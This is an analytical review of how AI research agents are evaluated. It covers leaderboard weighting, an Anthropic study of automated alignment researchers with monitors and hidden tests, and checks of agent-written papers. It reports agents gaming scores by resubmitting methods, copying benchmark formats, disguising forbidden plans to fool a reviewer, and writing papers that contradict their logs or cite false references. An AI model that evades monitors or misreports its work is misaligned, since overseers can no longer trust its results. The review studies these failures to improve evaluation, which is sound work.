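The evaluator probably should not raise AIME's weight to give it more influence, because that would mostly increase the influence of luck. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so one right answer by one model adds 0.83 points to the average across four models. At the current weight, that already adds 0.19 points to the composite, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.2-point lead over GPT-5.2. A better remedy is a competition test on which current agents score above 5%.

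A test's influence on the ranking also changes as agents' scores change, even if the weights stay the same. If every agent scored 85% on function calling, that test would no longer affect the ranking, and the order would depend on the other tests.

### Rankings that held and rankings that didn't

Several teams have now tested how their own leaderboards respond to different weights. The results look contradictory at first.

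In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models take part in ten online psychology experiments, with tasks such as remembering pictures or deciding when to leave a foraging patch. The composite score gives 15% to finishing the experiment, 35% to accuracy and 50% to reproducing behavioural patterns that people typically show. The four models ranked in the same order under the published weights and three alternatives, including one that counted only the behavioural patterns.

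Rankings on a finance leaderboard were fairly stable when the weights changed. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares four ways of weighting benchmarks in a tournament-style rating and reports correlations above 0.90 between every pair of the resulting rankings.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result for the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights at each of several levels of variation and recorded how often a different model came first. The third column is calculated from the distribution they used to draw the weights.

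| Variation in the weights | Leader changes | Typical distance of a weight from 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 12% of draws | 5 points |
| Moderate | 19% | 7 points |
| Every set of weights equally likely | 38% | 14 points |

In the last case, 23 different models reached the top. The usual leader was only 441st on the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark.

Reweighting can also change rankings within a single benchmark. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving different weights to groups of similar questions moved some models by as many as five places.

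The number of entries explains much of the contrast. CogArena compares four models, and adjacent models' composite scores differ by 8 to 14 points. No plausible change in the weights would close those gaps, particularly since the largest component ranks the models in the same order as the composite. On a leaderboard with 4,576 entries, many of them variants of the same few models, the top scores are bound to be close, and a tiny change in the weights can change which of several near-identical models ranks first. *BenchScope*'s 19% is therefore not a general estimate of how often reweighting changes the winner.

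A ranking can also be stable from run to run and still depend on the weights. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 investment-banking tasks. An AI grader checked an average of 150 requirements per task, weighted from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"). The models finished in the same order in all three runs, with GPT-5.4 first, but no model led in all six categories of requirement. For example, GPT-5.4 led on following instructions and internal consistency, while Claude Opus 4.6 led on presentation and on risk and compliance. A bank that cared only about those last two categories should therefore prefer Opus.

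#### Changing the components matters more

*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) ranks 50 commercial and open-source agents by a composite of benchmark performance (35%), user adoption (25%), social media sentiment (20%) and the health of the software project (20%). It reports that raising or lowering any one weight by 10 percentage points moves no agent by more than one place. Such a change can still alter which agent ranks first. When the composite is recalculated from the published scores with adoption at 35%, the coding agent Cline moves just ahead of Claude Code, which leads by 0.602 to 0.585 under the original weights.

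Removing components changes the rankings far more than adjusting their weights. Gao and colleagues compared the full composite with a benchmarks-only ranking for the 11 agents with published scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The correlation was only 0.25, and nine of the 11 agents moved by at least two places. Removing adoption raised the composite's correlation with SWE-bench from 0.03 to 0.57.

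Part of this comes from missing data. OpenAI Codex and Devin are closed products with no public code repository or downloads to count, so they score zero on adoption however many people use them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting drop reflects what they could observe, not the agents' quality.

Missing data mattered more than weights in CogArena too. The Qwen model often stopped before an experiment was over, and only 41 of its 100 sessions produced enough data to test for most of the behavioural patterns. Qwen comes last with 26.4 if every session counts, but scores 48.3 and overtakes GPT-5.4 nano if only the sessions with enough data count. Varying only the weights would not have revealed this change. Fernandez and colleagues report both versions.

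Sha and Zhao also conclude that the ranking on the Open LLM Leaderboard depends more on which benchmarks are included than on how they are weighted. They measured agreement with the full six-benchmark ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models. The best choice of four benchmarks gave a tau of 0.943, and the worst gave 0.764. Removing a component is mathematically the same as setting its weight to zero, but people who test a composite usually move its weights by only a few points. The choice of components is also often more arbitrary than the choice of weights.

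Their work also shows that individual ranks can change a lot even when the overall correlation is high. Removing one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, left a tau of 0.946, but the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The finance leaderboard's correlations of 0.90 would be compatible with similar changes, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the winner is secure has to check directly whether it stays first under other weights.

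### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

If reweighting can reverse an order only when components disagree, an evaluator could get a stable ranking by choosing components that agree, but a component that always agrees with the others adds nothing to the ranking.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They define diversity as how much the models' rankings differ from task to task, and sensitivity as how much the overall ranking changes after something that shouldn't matter, such as the addition of an irrelevant model. Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, implies that no reasonable way of combining rankings can completely prevent such changes. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings,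 Zhang and Hardt found that the more diverse ones were also more sensitive.

Two components are enough to see the cost of diversity. Put both on a scale with a standard deviation of one, and let their correlation across models be $\rho$. The composite with equal weights, $c = s_1 + s_2$, has variance $2 + 2\rho$ and a covariance of $1 + \rho$ with each component, so its correlation with either one is

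$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weights give a composite that correlates more strongly with both components at once. For two nearly identical benchmarks with $\rho = 0.96$, the composite has a correlation of 0.99 with each. In a group of 188 well-known models, scores on mathematics and on a test of multi-step reasoning had a correlation of −0.64, which limits the composite's correlation with each to 0.42. A ranking based on that composite would be a poor guide to either ability.

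The correlation depends on which models are compared as well as on the tests. Across all 4,576 models it was about +0.5, largely because bigger models tend to do better on both benchmarks. The same two benchmarks can therefore give a fairly stable ranking of a broad range of models but an arbitrary ranking of similar ones, which are the models people most often want to rank.

Agreement between components doesn't guarantee a stable winner either. By Sha and Zhao's measure, the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard carry about as much information as 1.7 independent scores. MMLU-Pro was almost a duplicate of another benchmark, yet removing it changed the leader. The trade-off between diversity and stability holds on average, but when the top scores are close, the ranking can be unstable whether or not the components are diverse.

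### What should evaluators report?

The simplest safeguard is to publish the component scores. Readers can then apply their own weights, and all the recalculations above were possible only because the teams did this. Fernandez and colleagues go further and treat the separate scores as their main result and the composite as a convenience for ranking. The drawback is that developers can claim first place if their model leads on any one of seven scores. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks eleventh overall but first in both programming and creative writing.

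An evaluator can also report how each system ranks over a range of weights. This is better than testing one alternative weighting, which may happen to leave the ranking unchanged. But the result depends on the range chosen. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the share of random weightings that produced a new leader went from 12% to 63%, depending on how extreme the weights could be. A sensible range would cover weights that somebody actually defends, and few people would defend basing an agent's whole score on AIME.

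Checking whether one configuration dominates another, meaning it scores at least as well on every benchmark, doesn't require choosing a range of weights. On PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 dominates 12 of the other 21 configurations, so no weights can put any of those 12 ahead of it. The other nine could each overtake it under some weights. They include its closest rivals, so dominance is least informative for the comparisons people care about most. It also ignores noise in the scores. Opus 4.6 fails to dominate the older Opus 4.5, run with the same software, only because it scored 24.7 on programming against 29.3, a gap smaller than either score's standard deviation (13.1 and 8.4, respectively).

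Fixing the weights before seeing any results makes it harder for a team to choose weights that favour its own system. PostTrainBench's formula does this fairly well, because it uses only the scores of the untrained and official models and could be applied before any agent had run. Weights fixed in advance can still be bad, however. The team should also fix the components, the baseline and the treatment of missing results in advance, since these can change the ranking more than the weights do.

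#### The case for a single number

Evaluators still have reason to use composites, because a search loop can't run without a single score and a company has to choose one agent. If the evaluator refuses to set weights, someone else will set them, probably with less knowledge of the components and without writing them down.

A composite is also less noisy than its parts. On PostTrainBench, the standard deviation for Opus 4.6 was 19.3 points on school maths and 17.8 on function calling, but only 1.8 on the composite. Many large differences between agents on individual tests might therefore reverse in another set of runs. In BankerToolBench, where each score combines many small checks, repeated runs differed by only one or two points.

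For this reason, Lau and colleagues recommend using their single score to compare models, but they admit that it's hard to interpret alone. So they also report how often the work would be nearly good enough to send to a senior banker, which was 16% of the time for GPT-5.4. That figure shows whether the best agent is any good, which no reweighting of the composite could show.

Using these methods would add one line to the PostTrainBench headline "Opus 4.6 came first". The longer version might give Opus 4.6's score as 23.2 ± 1.8, next to 18.1 for the few-shot baseline, and add that Opus 4.6 ranks first under both the published and equal weights but second or fifth without function calling.

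## How do the parts work together in one study of automated alignment researchers?

An Anthropic study published in August 2026 uses most of the techniques described so far: a composite score, a gate, hidden tests, isolated scoring and monitors. Research agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to stop behaviors such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user who is wrong. The study calls these agents automated alignment researchers, because alignment is the work of making AI models behave as people intend.

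Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) renamed their study from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to failures that existing benchmarks measure. The limit matters because *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

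### From an idea to a score

The study used five target models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each for one to three of the ten failures. Every failure had its own team of five agents. Four other agents first wrote a survey of published methods. The five then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the score stopped rising, and each repeated the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, chooses a method, and writes a short paper that explains the method and its data but contains no results.
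2. One monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or text written by the agent or a larger model. Another monitor rejects the method if the paper and the code don't match.
3. The agent's program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and posts the scores.

The harness freezes each paper before training, so an agent can't rewrite its reasoning to fit the result. Approval covers only the exact code that the monitors read, so they must review the method again after any edit.

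Without the ban on text from stronger models, an agent could have trained the small target model to imitate Claude, which would have raised the score without showing much about the method. Most methods (74%) instead trained the model partly on its own answers. The best method against deception asked the model factual questions in a neutral setting, then trained it to give the same answers when a prompt pressured it to lie. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything.

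The agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions. In Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong study, some agents inferred the correct labels from their scores. That is harder here because retraining a whole model gives an agent little control over individual answers.

### Scoring a method

The visible score for each failure comes from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the closed fraction $c$, which is the trained model's gain over the untrained model's score, divided by the gain needed to reach a perfect score of 1. On the hallucination benchmark RAGTruth, for example, the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that raised the score to 0.75 would have a closed fraction of $(0.75 - 0.577)/(1 - 0.577) = 0.41$.

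The composite is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, so it falls to zero if performance on any benchmark fails to improve. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its composite was only 26.4%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the remaining benchmark. An ordinary average would have been about 36%, partly hiding this weakness.

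A method must also pass a capability gate consisting of 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school maths problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with checkable instructions (IFEval). The evaluator rejects a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the untrained model's.

### How the unseen benchmark became a validation set

Each failure also had one benchmark that the agents never saw. It had to test the same kind of failure in a different setting, though how different varied. For prompt injection, the unseen benchmark tested the model on tasks where it used tools. For power seeking, it used new games from the same collection as two of the visible scores.

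For each of the ten failures, the method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The test is fair because the unseen benchmark played no part in choosing those methods.

Chen and colleagues then chose one method per failure to test on larger models and in audits. Among the leading methods on each leaderboard, they picked the one that did best on the unseen benchmark. Using the unseen benchmark to choose methods made it a validation set. If the top three methods were equally good, picking the highest scorer would overstate its performance by about 0.85 standard errors, or roughly three points on a benchmark with 200 questions. That bias is small, but they were right to look for a fresh test.

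The fresh test was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the target for one, three or five turns, trying to provoke the failure. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. Petri remained a proper test in the main experiments because nobody used its scores to choose a method.

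### Results on benchmarks, audits and larger models

The table shows the composite score of the best method that passed the gate.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed on visible benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
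| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
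| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

In the audits, the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. But the improvement varied far more than one would expect from the visible scores. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods, using 100 three-turn conversations for each.

| Model | Deception audit score | Prompt-injection audit score |
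|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Chosen method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The chosen methods closed similar shares of the visible gap, 82% for deception and 79% for prompt injection. If we measure the audit gap the same way, down to the safest score of 1, they closed about 28% for deception and 86% for prompt injection. These percentages are rough because the judge's scale may not be even, but the deception method clearly did much less in open conversation than on the benchmarks. The worst deception method shown had a positive visible score but made the model more deceptive than no training did.

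For both failures, a method near the median did almost as well in the audit as the chosen one. Chen and colleagues give three possible explanations: the agents may have reached the limit of what can be learned from these benchmarks, they may have reached the limit of what such small models can learn in 30 minutes, or progress may have continued too slowly to detect. They note that four methods per failure are too few to tell these explanations apart.

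Another experiment also suggests that a higher visible score near the top of a leaderboard may not mean a safer model. In two extra runs, the agents could train only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently surprising. For sycophancy, this raised the best visible score from 23% to 34%, but the new method did worse than the original in the audit and was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the original and extra runs both reached 41%, but the more surprising method was far safer in the audit.

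The gains also carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues applied each chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original and again found improvements on the unseen benchmarks and in nearly all the audits. Some of these models came from a different developer, which makes the result more convincing, but none had more than 14 billion parameters.

### Optimising a single benchmark

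To test whether several visible benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the full study would have included in the visible score, the results were −11.9% and 2.0%.

However, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the study's official unseen benchmark for prompt injection, as a chart in the first version shows. On that benchmark alone, the method would have seemed to generalise well. A single hidden test can fail to expose a narrow solution if the test resembles the benchmark that the agents optimised.

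A larger experiment on jailbreaks had three teams of eight agents, and each team could see a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had not been optimised for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results contradict the study's statement that an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" because it never sees the test examples. An agent that sees only its scores can still favor methods that suit one benchmark, though using several benchmarks makes this harder.

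The jailbreak experiment also showed why such a search needs a check on refusals, since a model can resist jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods rejected for refusing too much had higher visible scores than the accepted ones (80.1% against 28.6%, and 95.2% against 43.1%). In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the required minimum was 58%.

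### What produced the gains?

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with limits on the training methods that agents could use. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap when agents could create their own data and 6.0% when they could use only public data. When agents could create their own data and also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the best method closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, it closed 26.4%. For sycophancy, the choice of training objective mattered much more than the freedom to create data.

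The study also tested the agents without parts of their working environment. With the full environment, the best score after 150 methods was 23.3%. It fell to 17.1% without the shared leaderboard and forum, and rose to 29.4% when a literature survey prepared in advance replaced internet access. Each result comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than these gaps, so we can't tell from this experiment which parts were useful.

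### Losses that passed the gate

The capability gate was too weak to show that the trained models kept their abilities. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the accuracies before and after training, and $\text{SE}_0$ and $\text{SE}_1$ are their standard errors, two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when

$$p_0 - p_1 > 1.96\,(\text{SE}_0 + \text{SE}_1).$$

At an accuracy near 65% on 200 prompts, each standard error is about 3.4 points, so a model could lose about 13 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues put the largest passing loss at roughly 11 to 13 points across the tests and acknowledge that the gate rules out only a collapse.

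Instruction-following fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. No method lost enough to fail the gate. But if there were no real effect and each result were equally likely to go up or down, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten results aren't fully independent, because some of the methods shared a target model, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

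The overlap rule also requires a larger fall than a standard significance test would before counting it as a loss. For two independent samples, the standard test replaces the sum of the standard errors with $\sqrt{\text{SE}_0^2 + \text{SE}_1^2}$, which lowers the threshold in this example from 13 points to about 9. Most of the five largest falls would probably have counted as losses under that test. Because both models answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt could detect even smaller losses.

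Other abilities held up better. General knowledge stayed level or improved in eight of the ten cases, and school maths did so in seven. But the reward-hacking method, which had the best visible score, lost 10 points in maths.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The current version of the full study says they "largely" preserved capabilities, which fits the evidence better. Small tests made sense during the search because the evaluator had to run them on every method. A much larger test of just the ten chosen methods would have been feasible and would have measured the loss of capabilities more precisely.

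### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The study team implemented the ideas, trained the target models with three random seeds, and scored the ideas the same way as the agents' methods.

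The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. It took them 6.4 hours on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 10.9 hours. Counting only human ideas that passed the gate, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap for deception, and the best human idea closed 51%. The corresponding figures were 67% and 10% for jailbreaks, 26% and 12% for sycophancy, and 79% and 2% for prompt injection. On the other three failures, no human idea both passed the gate and scored above zero.

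Much of the agents' advantage seems to have come from repeated testing, so these numbers don't show that the agents had better ideas. The human researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't fix a method that narrowly failed. One human idea for deception closed 68% of the gap but failed the capability gate, and its author had no chance to try a gentler version, as an agent could have done. The best human and agent ideas for deception also used the same basic approach, which was to train the model to stick to its own honest answers under pressure.

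Selection bias also inflates the agents' results, because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and closed 80% of the gap on three 200-question benchmarks, where the untrained model had scored 50%. The best would look six or seven points better than it was, just by chance. That can't explain a lead of 31 points on deception or 77 on prompt injection. The 14-point lead on sycophancy is less secure, because its composite depends so heavily on the weakest benchmark that one extra point there adds about one point to the total.

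Anthropic's comparison for deception is more favorable to the agents, at 85% versus 20% for the humans. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages six individual ideas, good and bad. Comparing the best methods on both sides gives a much smaller difference.

Chen and colleagues, who also don't treat the experiment as a direct contest, suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. Cost is a strong argument for this arrangement. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128 in model use, excluding GPUs, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200.

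Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference when 30 such runs were compared with 30 unguided ones. On jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents a different human idea made the search more varied at first, but the variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Both groups of agents had read the same human research before they began, so these results don't show that human ideas are useless.

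### Monitoring and the 39 flagged methods

Several of the study's safeguards apply before an agent gets a score. The unseen data is stored under a separate user account that the agents' software can't read, and the evaluator rejects code that the monitors haven't approved. After each run, another monitor reads the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviews anything suspicious.

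This process flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. It counted attempts to cheat even if they failed. The categories overlap, so the numbers below add up to more than 39.

| Type of cheating | Methods | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score | 26 | 67% |
| Making training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 | 26% |
| Disguising a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer | 8 | 21% |

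Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a repeat of a method that already worked well and got a lucky score. No flagged method was chosen for any failure. The most common form of cheating also looks easy to prevent. The evaluator could detect unchanged code and return the old score, or the average of all its scores so far, instead of scoring it again.

The other two categories are more worrying, although they were less successful. One agent planned to describe its training data as "genuinely generic" so that the monitor wouldn't notice how closely it matched the instruction-following test. The frozen papers preserve what the agent told the reviewer, which makes this kind of deception easier to investigate later, but they don't guarantee that the reviewer will notice it in time.

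The 2.4% covers only detected cases, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the code monitor and the final review of suspicious cases, and other Claude models did the auditing. Using a judge from a different model family, as Akhbari advises, would reduce the risk that the agents and the models checking them share a blind spot.

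### When the audit becomes the visible score

Fixing one failure could make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches in which agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. They ran these searches on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using twelve agents for each. The visible score now came from Petri, because running 30 to 50 benchmarks for every method would have been too slow.

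With ten components, a plain geometric mean would often be zero because one hadn't improved. They therefore took the geometric mean of only the $m$ components that did improve and multiplied it by the share that improved:

$$\frac{m}{10}\left(\prod_{i:\,c_i>0} c_i\right)^{1/m}$$

This formula can lower a method's score when the method improves. If a method closes 40% of the gap on nine components and none on the tenth, it scores 36%. If it then closes 1% of the gap on the tenth, the score drops to about 28%, and it doesn't rise above 36% again until the tenth component passes about 14%. This did little obvious harm in the 32-billion-parameter run, where nine of the ten best accepted methods improved every component.

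Refusals were a bigger problem. The search had extra gates that rejected methods for incoherent answers, signs that the model knew it was being tested, a significant loss on any component, or more refusals of harmless requests. On the smaller of the two models, the best accepted method scored 21.6%, while the highest-scoring method reached 48.0%. The evaluator rejected that method for too many refusals, along with every other method that scored above 21.6%. The best accepted method only just passed the refusal gate. On the larger model, the best accepted score was 38.7% and the highest rejected score was 54.4%.

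The last experiment applied this approach to one of Anthropic's own models. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but hadn't gone through most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

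That is an impressive result, but Petri had both guided the search and supplied the final score, so it was no longer a separate test. The 65% is therefore a visible score, and it is the best of more than 50 attempts. The experiment is also only a mild example of a weaker model training a stronger one, since Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and the early Opus checkpoint scores 158.

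The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production process. But Sonnet started from a partly trained model and only had to improve on the ten failures in the audit, while the production process has to prepare a model for everything its users might ask.

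## What does a high score say about the quality of the research?

A high score on a hidden test is good evidence that a solution works on similar data. There is less evidence that a high score means the method would work on other problems, or that the research is sound and worth doing, although readers often infer both. Some evidence contradicts these inferences.

### Do the methods work on other problems?

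In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, the agents' best method recovered 97% of the performance gap on a chat task. Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' methods on maths and code. They allowed themselves to retune each method's settings, but not to add or remove parts.

According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code, where it did about twice as well as the human baseline. The second method recovered 75% on maths but made performance worse on code, a failure that could not have been predicted from its chat score. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

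This is a fairly good result for methods that agents had optimised on one dataset, but it covers only two methods. The new tasks also resembled the old one, since all three used the same pair of models and involved choosing between two answers.

A trial in Anthropic's production training system went less well. Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on data about which chat replies are more helpful. The best of several configurations improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Because they picked the best result, the true gain may be smaller.

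The method tries to correct the weak model's labels before training on them. It estimates the right answer $y$ for a pair of replies $x$ by combining the weak model's label $\tilde{y}$ with the strong model's own initial preference:

$$P(y \mid \tilde{y}, x) \propto P(\tilde{y} \mid y, x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is the reliability of the weak labels on examples like this one, and the second is the strong model's preference. Suppose the weak model picks reply A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model is 90% sure of reply B, the combined probability of B is 79%, so the method overrules the label. If the strong model is only 52% sure of B, the combined probability of A is 68%, so the method keeps the label.

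In the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences badly by making the model answer "A" or "B" immediately instead of letting it reason first. They may be right, but they haven't tested this.

Anthropic's summary calls the method tested in the production-scale trial the agents' "most effective method", but the full report describes a method that scored 0.78 on the chat task, not the one that scored 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would do at that scale.

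Anthropic concludes that agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they work with, and recommends giving them several datasets during the search. The August study of alignment failures used several benchmarks, and its methods carried over to somewhat larger models.

### Rated novelty and measured results

Whether research is worthwhile is a matter of judgement, and many evaluators now ask a language model to judge it. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues compared these judgements with measured results on MLRC-Bench. OpenAI's o1 explained the idea behind each agent's solution, then rated the solution from 1 to 5 on validity, clarity, rigour, generality and innovativeness.

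The correlation of −0.06 between novelty and effectiveness mentioned earlier comes from these ratings. The other qualities also correlated only weakly with effectiveness, and showing o1 the code made little difference. Agents that did worse than the simple baseline often still got favourable ratings.

The weak results for validity and rigour are more worrying than the weak result for novelty, because a valid, carefully built method should work more often. But even the best agent fell far short of the top human solutions, so few of the solutions o1 judged were effective. o1 is also a 2024 model, and a newer judge might do better.

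### Papers that look better than the work behind them

An agent's description of its work can also mislead a judge. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a setup they call ResearchArena to have three agents each write three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 117. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote up the results.

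An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored them on the 0–10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, compared with 5.34 for 100 human papers that ICLR had rejected and 5.59 for 100 that it had accepted. On this evidence, Claude Code's papers were about as good as a typical human submission.

The three agents then reviewed all the papers again with access to the code and logs, and the researchers checked each paper against its files by hand.

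| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with access to the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Claude Code's lead over Codex shrinks from 0.52 points to 0.09. Some of the false references are invented, and others are real papers cited with wrong details. Codex reported its results much more faithfully than Claude Code but more often ran too few experiments. It also frequently presented its papers as pilot studies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would get into a top conference.

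The drop in scores doesn't show how much difference the files made, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. No one reviewed the human papers with their files either, so we can't tell how far those scores would have fallen. The hand checks are better evidence, because a number in a paper either matches the one in the log or it doesn't.

The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at telling good human papers from bad ones. Its average scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for the human reviewers. This comparison favours the humans, because the conference had their scores when it made its decisions. Those decisions are also noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A second review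 would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, in its comments, the AI reviewer favoured accepting 52% of the rejected papers, so it is a weak filter.

Other benchmarks show similar gaps between papers and the files behind them. The survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reports that in AstaBench's tests of complete research projects, 16% of the checks on individual requirements seemed to pass in the paper but failed in the code or other files. In MLR-Bench, Claude Code reported unverified results from synthetic or placeholder data on eight of ten tasks.

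Reading the files can be partly automated. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 runs on 100 research tasks and sorted the failures into 45 types. On 50 runs that experts had labelled, a judge that could open files and run code found 81% of the failures, compared with 64% for a single call to a language model given only the transcript. Cohen's kappa for agreement with the experts (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.75 for the first judge and 0.53 for the second.

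The better judge also had a detailed rubric, nine rules based on earlier mistakes, and an automatic check that sent back poor analyses, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the files. The experts had used those 50 runs to refine the list of failures, so agreement might be lower on new runs.

### When the original researchers grade the work

A paper can match its files perfectly and still be poor research. Kirgis and colleagues, from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested research quality with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question of an unpublished paper, so it couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result.

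They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs.

The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, though they were impressed by its literature reviews and thought its first ideas were similar to their own early ones. The agent also did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant metric gaming, and the agent dropped its more marketable claims when its experiments didn't support them.

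The agent went wrong mainly in deciding what to do next. In the TabPFN run, it tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both runs finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

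Kirgis and colleagues describe five recurring problems:

- poor judgement about what is good enough to publish
- uncreative responses to flaws in the design
- failure to abandon dead ends
- poor use of time and money
- forgetting instructions

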